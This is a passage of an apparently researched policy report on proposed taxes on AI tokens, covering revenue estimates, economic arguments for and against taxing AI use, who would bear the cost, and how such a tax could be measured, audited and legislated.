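A weaker market could also slow the industry's growth, an effect the formula leaves out. Jensen expected the labs to run short of capital, and a tax that cut their sales would leave them with less money to train new models. If taxable spending started at $100 billion and grew by 60% a year instead of 68%, a 35% tax would raise about $518 billion over 2027–2030. The slower growth would reduce revenue by about as much as an elasticity of 0.5.

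With a constant elasticity, raising the tax above 35% would still bring in more money unless the elasticity were above about 3.9. A lower rate would lose fewer sales but raise less. Weinberg's 10% surcharge, applied to the same $1.71 trillion with an elasticity of 1, would raise about $156 billion, roughly a third as much as the 35% tax.

### Falling token prices

The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed falling prices among the objections to token taxes. It said prices had fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. The objection applies to a fixed tax per token. A percentage tax like Bridgewater's avoids it, but the revenue still depends on whether customers spend more or less as tokens get cheaper.

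If customers react strongly to prices, the tax would raise less revenue when it began but more each time token prices fell. If prices halve and the elasticity is 2, customers buy four times as many tokens and spend twice as much. With an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as many and spend the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about 40% more tokens and spend about 30% less. The low elasticity that makes the first row of the table look best would therefore shrink the tax base as AI became cheaper, unless customers kept finding new uses for it.

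So far, AI companies' sales have grown even as the price of any given ability has dropped fast. OpenAI's sales nearly tripled in a year. A 200-fold yearly fall probably describes the price of getting the same quality of answer, not the average price that customers pay. The research group Epoch AI estimated a fall of about that size in 2025 for models that matched a fixed level of performance. Many customers spend the saving on a newer, more expensive model or on longer tasks that use far more tokens.

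The revenue forecast therefore depends more on whether customers keep finding uses for more capable models than on how they react to a 35% price rise. If companies could do most of their work with good, very cheap models, the tax could raise less than forecast even if people used far more AI than today.

### Losses to other taxes

Part of the new revenue would replace money that the government already collects. A profitable company that pays $100 in token tax can deduct it as a business expense, which lowers its federal corporate tax by $21. If the company covers the token tax by lowering wages instead, its workers owe less income and payroll tax.

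The Joint Committee on Taxation, which produces Congress's official revenue estimates, allows for this whenever it assesses an excise tax, a tax on a particular good or service such as fuel or tobacco. It has traditionally subtracted about 25% from the expected revenue, and somewhat less in some recent years. A 25% reduction would turn the single-year figure of $444 billion (with an elasticity of 1) into a net gain of $333 billion, and the yearly average of $111 billion into about $83 billion.

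The government might lose less corporate tax at first if the AI labs bore much of the token tax themselves, because companies without profits owe no current tax on them. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported. Ramzanali complains more broadly that the AI boom relies partly on tax breaks and "contributes little to the public fisc". But many of the labs' customers are profitable, and if they paid the higher prices, the government would lose corporate tax from them instead.

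### Compared with existing taxes

The federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in fiscal year 2024. About $1.7 trillion came from payroll taxes, $530 billion from corporate income tax and roughly $100 billion from excise taxes.

A token tax that raised $600 billion a year would bring in more than the corporate income tax and about six times as much as all existing excise taxes combined. At $150 billion a year, it would still be the largest excise tax in the country but would raise less than a third as much as the corporate tax. Assuming an elasticity of 1, lower demand and lower revenue from other taxes would reduce the net gain from $150 billion to about $83 billion a year, or 5% of payroll tax revenue.

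The two readings imply very different tax cuts for workers under Bridgewater's plan. If the revenue were split equally three ways, $150 billion a year would pay for a payroll tax cut of about 3%, compared with 12% for $600 billion. Revenue from Casar's excise tax on tokens would also be divided, since he wants it to fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov.

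The token tax would also raise little compared with the revenue that AI could put at risk. Taxes on labour generate two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a research brief for the RAND Corporation. In 2024 that would have been about $3.3 trillion. A net gain of $333 billion a year from the token tax would replace a tenth of that amount, and $83 billion would replace about one-fortieth.

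Whether the token tax could offset such losses depends on how many dollars of wages each dollar of AI replaces. Employers and workers together pay 15.3% in payroll tax on most wages. If a company spends $1 on AI and pays $1 less in wages, the government loses about 15 cents of payroll tax and gains 35 cents from the token tax. If that $1 replaces $3 of wages, the government loses about 46 cents and still gains only 35. It breaks even at about $2.30 of wages, or less once lost income tax is included. Workers who find new jobs start paying tax again, so the lasting loss may be much smaller. But employers replace workers with AI mainly when it is far cheaper, and a tax on AI spending then recovers the smallest share of the lost revenue.

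## What economic theory says about taxing AI use

Economists have made serious arguments for taxing AI use, but those arguments don't support a fixed 35% rate on all of it. Bridgewater's argument that AI-generated work should have no tax advantage over human work supports a rate about half as high. Standard tax theory would exempt businesses entirely, even though they are the customers whose AI might replace workers. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will replace workers or make them more valuable, and whether the government has better ways to help the people who lose out.

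### A $100,000 salary and a $100,000 AI bill

An unmarried employee without children who earns $100,000 in 2026 costs the employer $107,650, including $7,650 in payroll tax but excluding health insurance and other benefits. The employee pays another $7,650 in payroll tax and about $13,200 in federal income tax, and takes home about $79,200. The government collects roughly $28,500 in total, or 26% of what the employer spends.

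If an AI service could do the same job for $100,000, the employer would save $7,650 by switching. A 35% levy would raise the price of the AI to $135,000, which is $27,350 more than the employee costs. (Corporate tax treats the two expenses alike.)

The employee's own taxes matter too, because they affect what salary people will accept. Suppose this employee would be willing to do the job for $79,200. The AI uses $100,000 worth of chips, electricity and engineers' time, yet the employer chooses it because taxes push the cost of the employee above $100,000. That choice is wasteful, and Bridgewater's argument is right on this central point.

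The levy that would remove this advantage depends on which taxes count:

| Taxes included in the comparison | Levy on AI that would equalise treatment |
|---|---|
| Employer's half of payroll tax | 8% |
| Both halves of payroll tax | 17% |
| Payroll and income tax on the employee; no existing tax on AI income | 36% |
| Payroll and income tax on the employee; 15% existing tax on AI income | 16% |

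Bridgewater's 35% levy would therefore restore parity almost exactly if the government currently collected nothing from what businesses spend on AI. But that money becomes someone's wages, profit or interest, and the government taxes much of it. The 15% in the last row is the rate that Dynan and colleagues assume for the extra capital income AI generates. At that rate, a 35% levy would overshoot parity, with the government taking 37% of what a business spent on AI, compared with 26% of what it spent on the employee.

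Adjusting for state income tax strengthens the case for a levy, but adjusting for Social Security weakens it, because contributions earn the employee a pension, which an AI system doesn't need. If the employee values half of the $12,400 in contributions as retirement saving, the levy in the last row falls from 16% to about 7%.

The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) cites an average tax of about 35% of labour costs on single workers across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Bridgewater's rate has a different base, so the OECD figure does not directly support it. The OECD figure is a share of the employer's total cost, including tax, whereas a token tax is a percentage of the price before tax. A 35% token tax would be only 26% of the total bill, and matching the OECD figure would require a token tax of 54%.

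### How lightly does the government tax machines?

Economists disagree about the size of AI's existing tax advantage. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated effective tax rates of about 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. Michel doubts these numbers in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, citing other economists' criticisms of the method. In the July article, Michel argued that labour and capital both face top federal tax rates of about 40% and average rates close to half that.

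Much of the gap arises because the two sides measure different things. A company that buys a $100 server can deduct the full price at once, which saves it $21 in corporate tax, and later pays 21% of what the server earns. The government has in effect paid for 21% of the server in exchange for 21% of its earnings. If the server earns only enough to cover the cost of financing it, the government gains almost nothing. But if the company makes an unusually large profit, the government shares in it, and shareholders may also owe tax.

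Dynan and colleagues allow for both cases. Using estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, they put the tax rate at around 6% on new equipment that only just breaks even. They calculate a rate of 28% for existing assets and unusually high profits. Their 15% comes from combining the two kinds of income and subtracting something for tax evasion.

The parity argument is therefore strongest when AI companies earn ordinary returns in a competitive market, and weakest when they become too powerful, which is what Bridgewater worries about. If they became hugely profitable monopolies, they would already pay tax on those profits at about the same rate as the $100,000 salary, so parity would require no levy.

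Even a correctly set levy would change fewer hiring decisions than the comparison suggests. At 35%, it would protect the employee's job only if the AI cost between about $80,000 and $107,650. If the AI cost $20,000, the levy would add $7,000 and the employer would still save more than $80,000 by switching. The levy would mostly protect jobs in which AI is barely cheaper than a person, which are also the jobs in which automation brings the economy the smallest gain.

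### The case against taxing business inputs

The standard objection to a token tax comes from a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They concluded that when every practical tax distorts people's choices, a government should tax what households earn and buy, but not the goods and services that businesses buy from one another to make their products.

Suppose a law firm can have a contract reviewed by AI for $100 or by a paralegal for $120. A 35% levy raises the cost of the AI to $135, so the firm uses the paralegal. The client gets the same review, but it takes $20 more in resources, and the government collects no token tax. If the government taxed the client's final bill instead, the firm would still use AI because it would still be cheaper. That tax would preserve what economists call production efficiency, meaning that the economy gets as much as it can from its resources.

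A defender of parity would reply that part of the paralegal's $120 is tax, so the paralegal's work may use fewer resources than the AI. But in Diamond and Mirrlees's model, a tax on business inputs is still the wrong remedy, because the government could achieve the same result with less waste by adjusting taxes on wages and household purchases. If taxes on work are too high, the simplest answer is to cut them. Eliminating payroll taxes would lower the cost of employing people by roughly 15%, according to Dynan and colleagues, though it would weaken the idea that workers earn their Social Security and Medicare benefits.

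A tax on inputs can also build up along a supply chain. If a software company pays a tax on the tokens it buys and its customers pay a tax on the finished AI product, the government taxes the same tokens twice. Value-added taxes, which most rich countries have, avoid this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases.

Korinek and Lockwood apply this reasoning directly to AI. They would limit token taxes to final, non-business uses as long as humans remain the main consumers. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, but the Brookings Institution, which published the paper, says Anthropic had no input.) They also distinguish between taxing chips and data centres and taxing the services this equipment provides, a distinction Albrecht highlights in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. A token tax falls on the services, so it doesn't directly tax building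 a data centre, but a tax on business use would still make the investment less profitable.

Exempting businesses would undo much of Bridgewater's plan. If households accounted for a quarter of AI spending (an invented share), the same 35% tax would raise a quarter as much. The tax would also do nothing to equalise the treatment of AI and employees, because an employer buying AI to do a job would not pay it. A lawmaker has to choose between the parity argument, which requires taxing business use, and the production-efficiency argument, which rules it out.

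Diamond and Mirrlees's result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the government can tax every kind of labour and every product that households buy, each at its own rate. It also assumes that markets are competitive, that companies either earn no excess profits or pay them all in tax, and that nobody's production harms anyone else. The United States doesn't meet these conditions. For example, it has no national consumption tax, so Congress would have to create the one that Korinek and Lockwood prefer. Most economic arguments for taxing business use of AI start from one of these unmet conditions.

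### Costs that employers ignore

Arthur Pigou, an English economist, argued a century ago that taxing people for harm they cause others can make the economy more efficient. A carbon tax works this way. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, has suggested that a token tax could similarly discourage excessive use of AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic首席经济学家：AI或让劳动收入占比暴跌，未来要征“Token税”？*, a short Chinese summary of the remarks. McCrory reasoned that automation harms outsiders and that workers can't easily protect themselves against the effects of unemployment. McCrory also said the tax idea needed more research.

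The harm to displaced workers can be large. Dynan and colleagues cite research that attributes nearly half of the average fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change. A decade after telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, many of the operators were in lower-paying occupations or had stopped working. Another study found that men who lost long-held jobs had much higher death rates in the following year, and that the effect lasted at least two decades. Employers have little reason to consider these harms when deciding whether to automate.

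However, not every lost wage is a loss to society. When a new restaurant draws customers away from an old one, gains to the new owner and the diners offset the old owner's loss. The wages an employer saves go to its owners, its customers or an AI company. Society loses when displaced people spend months without work, when their skills go to waste or when they become ill. The right tax would reflect those losses, which are smaller than the full salary.

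As Santens (2026) describes it in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, "The AI Layoff Trap" by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argues that companies can get caught in a race to automate that hurts them all and that none can stop alone. A company that lays off a worker saves the whole salary, but the loss from the worker's reduced spending is spread over hundreds of businesses. If every company does the same, they all lose customers. The paper recommends a tax on automation. Its argument is strongest if the people who receive the savings spend little of them. Dynan and colleagues see some risk of this, because wealthy owners of capital save a large part of their income. But the government and the Federal Reserve can support spending in other ways.

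Another problem with the carbon comparison is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the effect of a million tokens depends on what they are used for. They might be used to replace a clerk, help a nurse make a diagnosis or write a bedtime story. A token tax charges the same for all three if the tokens cost the same.

The levy is also a poor measure of the harm to workers. Suppose a company replaces an employee with AI that costs $90,000 a year. The levy is $31,500 a year, or $315,000 over ten years, even if the employee finds an equally good job in six months. If the AI costs $9,000 a year, the employee loses just as much, but the levy is only $3,150 a year. A charge for each layoff would match the harm more closely, although companies could avoid it by not replacing people who leave.

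In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list other ways AI can harm outsiders, such as putting environmental pressure on local communities, hurting creative workers, and creating dangers when powerful models are developed too fast. They also argue that correcting such harms should not be the only purpose of AI taxes. Each harm would need its own tax rate, and several would need a tax on something other than tokens. For example, a tax on a data centre's pollution would give its owner a reason to use cleaner power, while a token tax would not.

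### Taxing profits and replacing taxes on wages

Another argument for a token tax is that the better alternatives are hard to use. Economists generally like taxes on rents, which are profits above the minimum a company needed to invest. If a lab would have built a data centre for a 10% return and earns 30%, the government could take half of the extra 20 points and the lab would still have built it.

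Korinek and Lockwood explain how a government might tax only rents. Companies would deduct all their investment immediately but could not deduct interest. To avoid discouraging risky projects, the government would also have to compensate companies for losses as readily as it taxed their gains. Even then, it couldn't easily distinguish a rent from the reward for a gamble that paid off, since a lab earning 30% may be the only one of ten that didn't go bankrupt.

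A token tax is cruder than a profit tax, but it doesn't require anyone to measure profit, and it brings in money from labs that report losses. If competition keeps labs from raising their prices, the tax takes some of their rents. In markets with little competition, a dominant lab already sells less AI than would be best for the economy because it charges well above cost, and a tax that raises the price further reduces sales even more.

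The erosion of wages as a tax base provides a longer-term argument. Korinek and Lockwood derive a formula for the most that a government could ever collect from taxing labour, as a share of the economy's output:

Maximum revenue = (1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when capital receives a third of income, roughly its share today. It falls to 33% when capital receives 60%, and to less than 10% when capital receives 90%. Revenue in dollars could still rise if AI made the economy much larger.

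To replace the lost revenue, Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption in general. Wealthy people would pay the tax whenever they spent money, whether it came from AI, property or inheritance. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the US could replace every existing tax with a tax of about 37.5% on all consumption, which is nearly the same rate Bridgewater proposes for the AI industry alone.

Tax Foundation economists writing in Fortune (2026) draw the same conclusion from history. The United States relied mainly on tariffs and excise taxes early in the Industrial Revolution, and later economic change led it toward broader taxes. A token tax would be another narrow excise tax.

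Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI directly only in a much more distant future, when autonomous systems keep most of what they produce and use it for their own growth. They compare the problem to harvesting, where society decides how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax is about 4% of the value of the AI capital, which matches a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. The tax would apply to the machines themselves, whether or not anyone was buying tokens.

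### Four scenarios for the federal budget

The wage base may not shrink for decades, if it ever does. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* warns that 20% unemployment could cut tax revenue from workers by about a fifth. That calculation leaves out the extra profits and growth that would probably come with such rapid automation. Dynan and colleagues include both, though they assume far fewer job losses. They start from the CBO's forecast that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years, and then add the effects of AI:

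| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 126% |
| Lost jobs and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 126% |
| Permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

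AI reduces the debt in every scenario, so these results don't show that the government needs a token tax to pay for its existing commitments. But the improvement is partly an artefact of the forecasting rules. With shared gains, debt is 39 points lower, of which 30 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy and only two from higher revenue relative to GDP. Congress has usually let most spending grow with the economy, and if it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear.

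In the scenarios in Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, debt falls just as far when AI's gains go to the top and nobody loses a job as when workers do lose their jobs, although the paper concludes that it falls most with job losses. Debt falls further when the gains go to the top than when they are shared because rich households pay higher tax rates.

The last scenario is the best fiscal argument for taxing AI's gains more heavily. AI adds twice as much to annual productivity growth as in the second scenario, yet debt ends up the same because the new income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues assume the government taxes that income at 15%. If it used 25.9%, the average federal rate for the richest fifth, debt would fall to about 81% of GDP, lower than today.

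A token tax is only one way to close that gap. Congress could also raise the corporate tax or tax capital gains at death, which would reach profits from AI even at companies that sell no tokens. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment and could push it abroad. They don't recommend a particular AI tax. They favour policies that would be useful in several scenarios, perhaps designed to expand automatically if, for example, capital's share of income rose above a set level.

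### A tax rate that changes with wages

Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell take the idea of automatic adjustment further. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, they extend a leading economic model of automation and compare policies in two scenarios, one where AI mainly replaces workers and one where it mainly complements them by making them more productive and more valuable to employers.

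An AI tax designed for a world where AI displaces workers causes large losses in a world where AI increases hiring. Suppose AI lets an accountant serve twice as many clients, and lower prices attract so many new clients that firms hire more accountants. A 35% tax would then hold back both hiring and pay. A subsidy designed for this second world would speed up harmful job losses in the first. Choi and Connell call any fixed policy "unacceptably fragile" because even the heads of leading AI companies disagree about which world is coming.

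Their alternative is to tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when they rise. Of the policies they compare, only this one improves welfare in both worlds. They would first equalise the existing taxes on capital and labour. Congress would then create a national sales tax on AI use, and an independent body would adjust the rate in response to changes in real wages or in unemployment caused by AI. The rate could go below zero, which means the government would pay people to use AI.

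The rule would be much harder to apply than to model. Wages also fall because of recessions, inflation and trade, and Dynan and colleagues expect it to be very difficult to identify which job losses are due to AI. If the independent body mistook a recession for automation, it would raise a tax on businesses when they were already struggling.

Choi and Connell's tax would also be an unreliable way to pay for the shares in Bridgewater's proposal. If AI turned out to raise wages, the tax would bring in nothing or even cost the government money. A government can't expect the same tax rate to both correct harm from automation and fund a programme.

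Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago economist and former governor of India's central bank, would deal with the uncertainty more simply, by setting the token tax low at first and raising it gradually as the government learned from experience. His Chicago Booth Review article, *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, accepts the parity argument. It is an opinion piece with no formal model, and it doesn't propose a rate.

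Rajan would pair the tax with a credit for training workers. A company could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker remained employed, even at another company, so a $3,000 credit could save it $1,000 a year for three years. Congress could limit the credit to reducing a company's token tax. The credit would reward companies directly when workers stay employed, which a token tax is meant to encourage but does only indirectly on its own.

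### Why the economists reach different answers

Choi and Connell, Rajan, and Dynan and colleagues use different methods, but all think the present system favours capital over labour. Michel disputes this. Those who favour a token tax would limit it to consumers, vary it or start it low. The AI Daily Brief noted that even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has predicted severe job losses, once suggested a levy of only 3% on revenue from AI models.

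They differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the rest of government. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government can tax consumption broadly and send the money to people who need it, which leaves little reason to interfere with how companies work. But in a 2025 paper with Joseph Stiglitz, Korinek assumes that redistribution is costly and finds that a tax on technologies that replace workers can be worthwhile, because it encourages companies to develop tools that help workers instead. The tax stops being effective once human labour has lost most of its value.

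The purpose of the tax matters as well. Simon Johnson, another Nobel laureate, called a tax on computing "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026). A high tax that greatly reduced AI use would serve that goal, but Bridgewater's proposal depends on people continuing to buy AI, because the tax pays for the shares.

### Who would end up paying

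AI companies would send the token tax to the government, but who bears its cost would depend largely on whether sellers or buyers of AI services can more easily cut back in response to the tax.

During a severe shortage of computing capacity, which Bridgewater expects to last well into 2027, labs would bear most of the tax. They can't quickly build more data centres, and they gain nothing by leaving existing ones idle. If customers were willing to pay $100 for the available capacity, the total price would stay at $100, with $74 going to the lab and $26 to the government. AI use would hardly fall, so the tax would save few jobs at first.

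Over several years, investors would respond to the lower returns by building fewer data centres, and prices would rise. Suppose a 1% increase in price leads labs to supply 3% more AI and customers to buy 1% less. After a 35% tax, customers would pay about $125 for what used to cost $100. The lab would keep $93 and the government would collect $32, so customers would bear more than three-quarters of the tax. If labs could expand at constant cost, the price would eventually reach $135 and customers would bear the whole tax.

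A person with a $20 monthly subscription would pay up to $84 more a year. The full 35% would add 0.7% to the costs of a company that spends 2% of its budget on AI. Businesses could pass their share of the tax on to customers, especially if their competitors faced the same tax. An exporter with untaxed foreign rivals would find it harder to raise prices, so its owners or workers would bear more of the burden.

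The tax's effect on workers depends on whether AI replaces them or helps them do their jobs. A call-centre worker would gain if the tax made an automated replacement too expensive. A programmer who uses $30,000 of AI a year would become $10,500 more expensive to employ, and some of that could come out of the programmer's pay. The tax could hurt some of the people whose wages Bridgewater wants to protect.

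If labs bore the tax, their profits would fall and their shares would lose value. Each dollar of revenue would then buy the government more shares, but each share would entitle citizens to a smaller profit.

### Large firms and small ones

Large companies use AI more than small ones. In May 2026, 37% of US firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 20% of those with fewer than 20, according to Census Bureau data cited by Chicago Booth Review. Large companies would therefore probably pay most of the tax at first. But the tax could strengthen their position against smaller competitors, as The AI Daily Brief argues, because they can negotiate discounts, run their own models and spread the cost of failed experiments over much larger sales.

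A percentage tax preserves the percentage discount that a large firm gets, while a fixed charge per token shrinks it. If a small firm pays $100 and a large one pays $80 for the same service, a 35% tax raises the prices to $135 and $108, so the large firm still pays 20% less. Per-token charges totalling $35 for each firm would raise the prices to $135 and $115, cutting the large firm's discount to about 15%.

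An exemption for companies that run their own models could give large firms a much bigger advantage. A company with a $10 million AI bill could avoid up to $3.5 million a year in tax, enough to hire several engineers to run an open-weight model. A shop that spends $2,000 a year on AI could save only $700, which would not pay for a week of an engineer's time. Companies that train their own models, such as Google, would benefit most, since they could use AI throughout their business without buying tokens.

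Higher prices could also discourage new businesses. Rajan gives the example of someone who wants to sell driftwood furniture but can't afford a web programmer and an accountant. AI might do both jobs cheaply enough for the business to open. If it cost $1,000 a year, a 35% tax would add $350, still far less than the cost of hiring either professional. The tax would hurt a software start-up more if it spends most of its money on tokens and competes with a company that owns its model.

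## How a token tax would be measured and collected

The government could use invoices to collect a 35% tax on most AI sales, without counting tokens. If the tax were a fixed charge per token, or if it covered AI that isn't sold, such as a model that a company runs for itself, the government would have to count tokens, and nobody has yet shown a reliable way to do that.

Bridgewater has made public few details of how the tax would work. The proposed rate is a percentage, and the firm accepts that it would have to pay the tax itself, according to HedgeCo.Net. In August 2026, the labour-law blog OnLabor described the plan as a consumption tax meant to remove AI's tax advantage, which means taxing AI that businesses buy. Neither Bridgewater's web summaries nor the trade press specified who would send the tax to the government, which sellers would be exempt, or how the tax would treat free services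 and in-house models.

### Adding the tax to the bill

The most detailed design comes from Irwin and colleagues, three researchers at Oxford. They chose a percentage surcharge, which the AI company would collect from its customers and pass to the government. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

Unlike Bridgewater, they would also exempt AI that businesses buy to make their own products. The seller would then need to know why each customer was buying. US states with sales taxes let business buyers present an exemption certificate, and European sellers check a buyer's value-added tax (VAT) number. Both methods work well for a bank with a large contract, but less well for a freelance designer who uses one $20 subscription for client work and recipes.

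Adding a percentage tax to a bill is routine. Airlines, for example, add a 7.5% federal tax to domestic tickets and send the money to the Internal Revenue Service. AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers, as Rep. Greg Casar argued in an op-ed on his office's website.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone can define a token. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he said in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). This is a serious problem for a fixed charge per token. A percentage tax on AI sales only requires defining an AI sale, which is also difficult but doesn't depend on how software divides up text.

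Tying the law to today's billing methods would be risky. A 3% federal tax on long-distance phone calls once applied to charges that varied with both distance and time. Phone companies then switched to charging by time alone, and several appeals courts ruled in 2005 and 2006 that the tax no longer covered those calls. The government stopped collecting it on long-distance calls and refunded about three years of payments. A tax on "tokens" could fail in the same way if AI companies started charging by the completed task.

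### Checking the token counts

Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies, which run many labs' models in their data centres, calculate and report the tax. They worry that a dishonest AI company could overcharge its customers while reporting too few tokens to the government, because only the company can see everything its model generates.

The cloud company would first compare the lab's token count with its own records, without looking inside the model. Cloud companies already record how much computing a customer uses and whether the job is training or inference. They would have to start recording tokens too, without reading customers' private messages. A lab could still cheat. The same text can often be split into tokens in several valid ways, so the lab could report whichever gave the lowest count. It could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it named, or leave out reasoning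 that the auditor can't see.

Irwin and colleagues suggest several technical remedies for researchers to develop. One is to watermark a model's output with a hidden statistical pattern, which could help an auditor confirm which model produced it and how many tokens it used. Another is to run the model in a sealed part of a chip that can certify what software ran there.

If the outside check failed, the cloud company would charge the lab tax on a standard number of tokens per request, the average for that type of model and language. An independent commission would update the averages. The idea comes from Norway, which uses official "norm" prices to tax oil companies. But an average is a poor estimate of actual use when one request takes a few hundred tokens and another starts an agent that uses several million. The rule could also reward labs for hiding their token counts. If the standard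 were 10,000 tokens per request and a lab's model used 30,000, the lab would cut its tax by two-thirds by making its true count impossible to check.

As a last resort, the law would require labs to let outside auditors inspect how their models generated answers and count the tokens directly. Labs would fight this requirement because it would expose their trade secrets.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the outside checks and standard counts are still unsolved, so for now the government would need the inside inspections. They nevertheless rate a token tax "high" for auditability, a rating that depends on technology still to be developed. The cloud companies may also have conflicts of interest. Google trains its own models and runs them in its own data centres, so under this design it would check itself. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in labs whose models they host.

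However, the tax that Irwin and colleagues define would rarely need this machinery. It is a percentage of the token bill, so to evade it, a lab would have to hide the customer's payment as well as the tokens. Ordinary tax auditors already look for hidden payments by comparing tax returns with bank deposits and customers' invoices.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar introduced his bill on 6 August 2026 with two fellow Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The House sent it to the committees that handle labour and tax law (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026).

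The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models (general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT). Each company would pay the larger of two amounts every year, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill: 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process, or 3% of its revenue from AI services, including certain deals with affiliated companies. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. The tax would start a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency.

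These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, on a measure that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. Above 5%, both rates rise by a formula. An ordinary recession would therefore raise the tax even if AI caused none of the job losses.

In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said he wanted two measures so that companies couldn't lower their tax by changing the definition of a token. The token measure wouldn't affect the tax on ordinary sales. A company that sells $100 of tokens at the market price would owe $2 under the token measure and $3 under the revenue measure, so it would pay $3. The token measure gives the larger amount only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which could happen if the company gives most of its AI away or uses it internally. If a lab had AI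 revenue of $10 billion but its models processed tokens worth $20 billion, it would owe $400 million instead of $300 million.

How much AI use the tax would cover depends on which tokens it counts. PolicyRisk refers to tokens that a company's models process, which would include free and internal use. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to tokens that companies sell, which might exclude both.

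All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to create jobs in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week) and include health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money each year could pay for job training.

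On $200 billion of AI sales, Casar's starting rate of 3% would raise $6 billion, while Bridgewater's 35% would raise $70 billion before any fall in demand. Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who supports Casar's bill, argued that the low starting rate is a strength because the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong.

### A fixed charge or a percentage

In an essay in late August 2026, Bill Gates supported taxing AI tokens and robots. Like Bridgewater, he objects that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Osmonbekov reported. Gates would go further than Bridgewater by reserving some jobs for humans, according to Transformer. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, opposes Gates's tax but doesn't mind higher taxes on the very rich. The investor Mark Cuban has also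 suggested taxing tokens, according to the accounting firm Eide Bailly.

Tom Steyer proposed a unit tax as a Democratic candidate for governor of California. Large AI companies would pay "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" they process, Bloomberg Government reported, but Steyer didn't give the fraction. If the unit were a token, the fraction would have to be tiny. A tax of a tenth of a cent per token would come to $1,000 per million tokens, whereas the AI company in the earlier law-firm example charges $5 to $25 for the same number.

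The law firm example also shows that the two kinds of tax treat cheap and expensive models differently. Suppose a cheaper model could summarise the same contract at a twentieth of the price per token. The table's unit tax of $1.92 per million tokens raises as much as a 35% tax when the firm uses the expensive model.

| 41,000 tokens, read and written | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
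| Price before tax | 22.5 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 35% tax | 7.9 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Total with 35% tax | 30.4 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Unit tax | 7.9 cents | 7.9 cents |
| Total with unit tax | 30.4 cents | 9.0 cents |

The unit tax is seven times the cheap model's price, so the cheap model goes from costing a twentieth as much as the expensive model to almost a third as much. Someone who wants the tax to reflect lost work might approve, since both models replace the same hour of a paralegal's time. But a unit tax would cause the largest percentage price increases for the models that students and small firms can most easily afford.

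Irwin and colleagues don't distinguish clearly between a fixed tax per token and a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing the number of calculations a computer performs, because a lab that made its model twice as efficient would pay half as much tax on calculations while producing the same 1,000 tokens. A fixed tax per token would avoid this problem, but the percentage surcharge they propose would also halve if the lab passed its whole saving on to customers.

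Congress could combine a percentage tax on token sales with a small fixed charge per token. Domestic airline passengers already pay both kinds of tax: 7.5% of the fare, plus about $5 for each flight segment. The per-token charge would keep some revenue coming in as prices fell, but the government would then need reliable token counts.

### Tokens that differ between models

Two labs can split the same contract into different numbers of tokens, and a lab can change how it splits text whenever it releases a new model. If a new method turned a 40,000-token contract into 30,000 tokens, a fixed tax per token would raise a quarter less for processing the same text.

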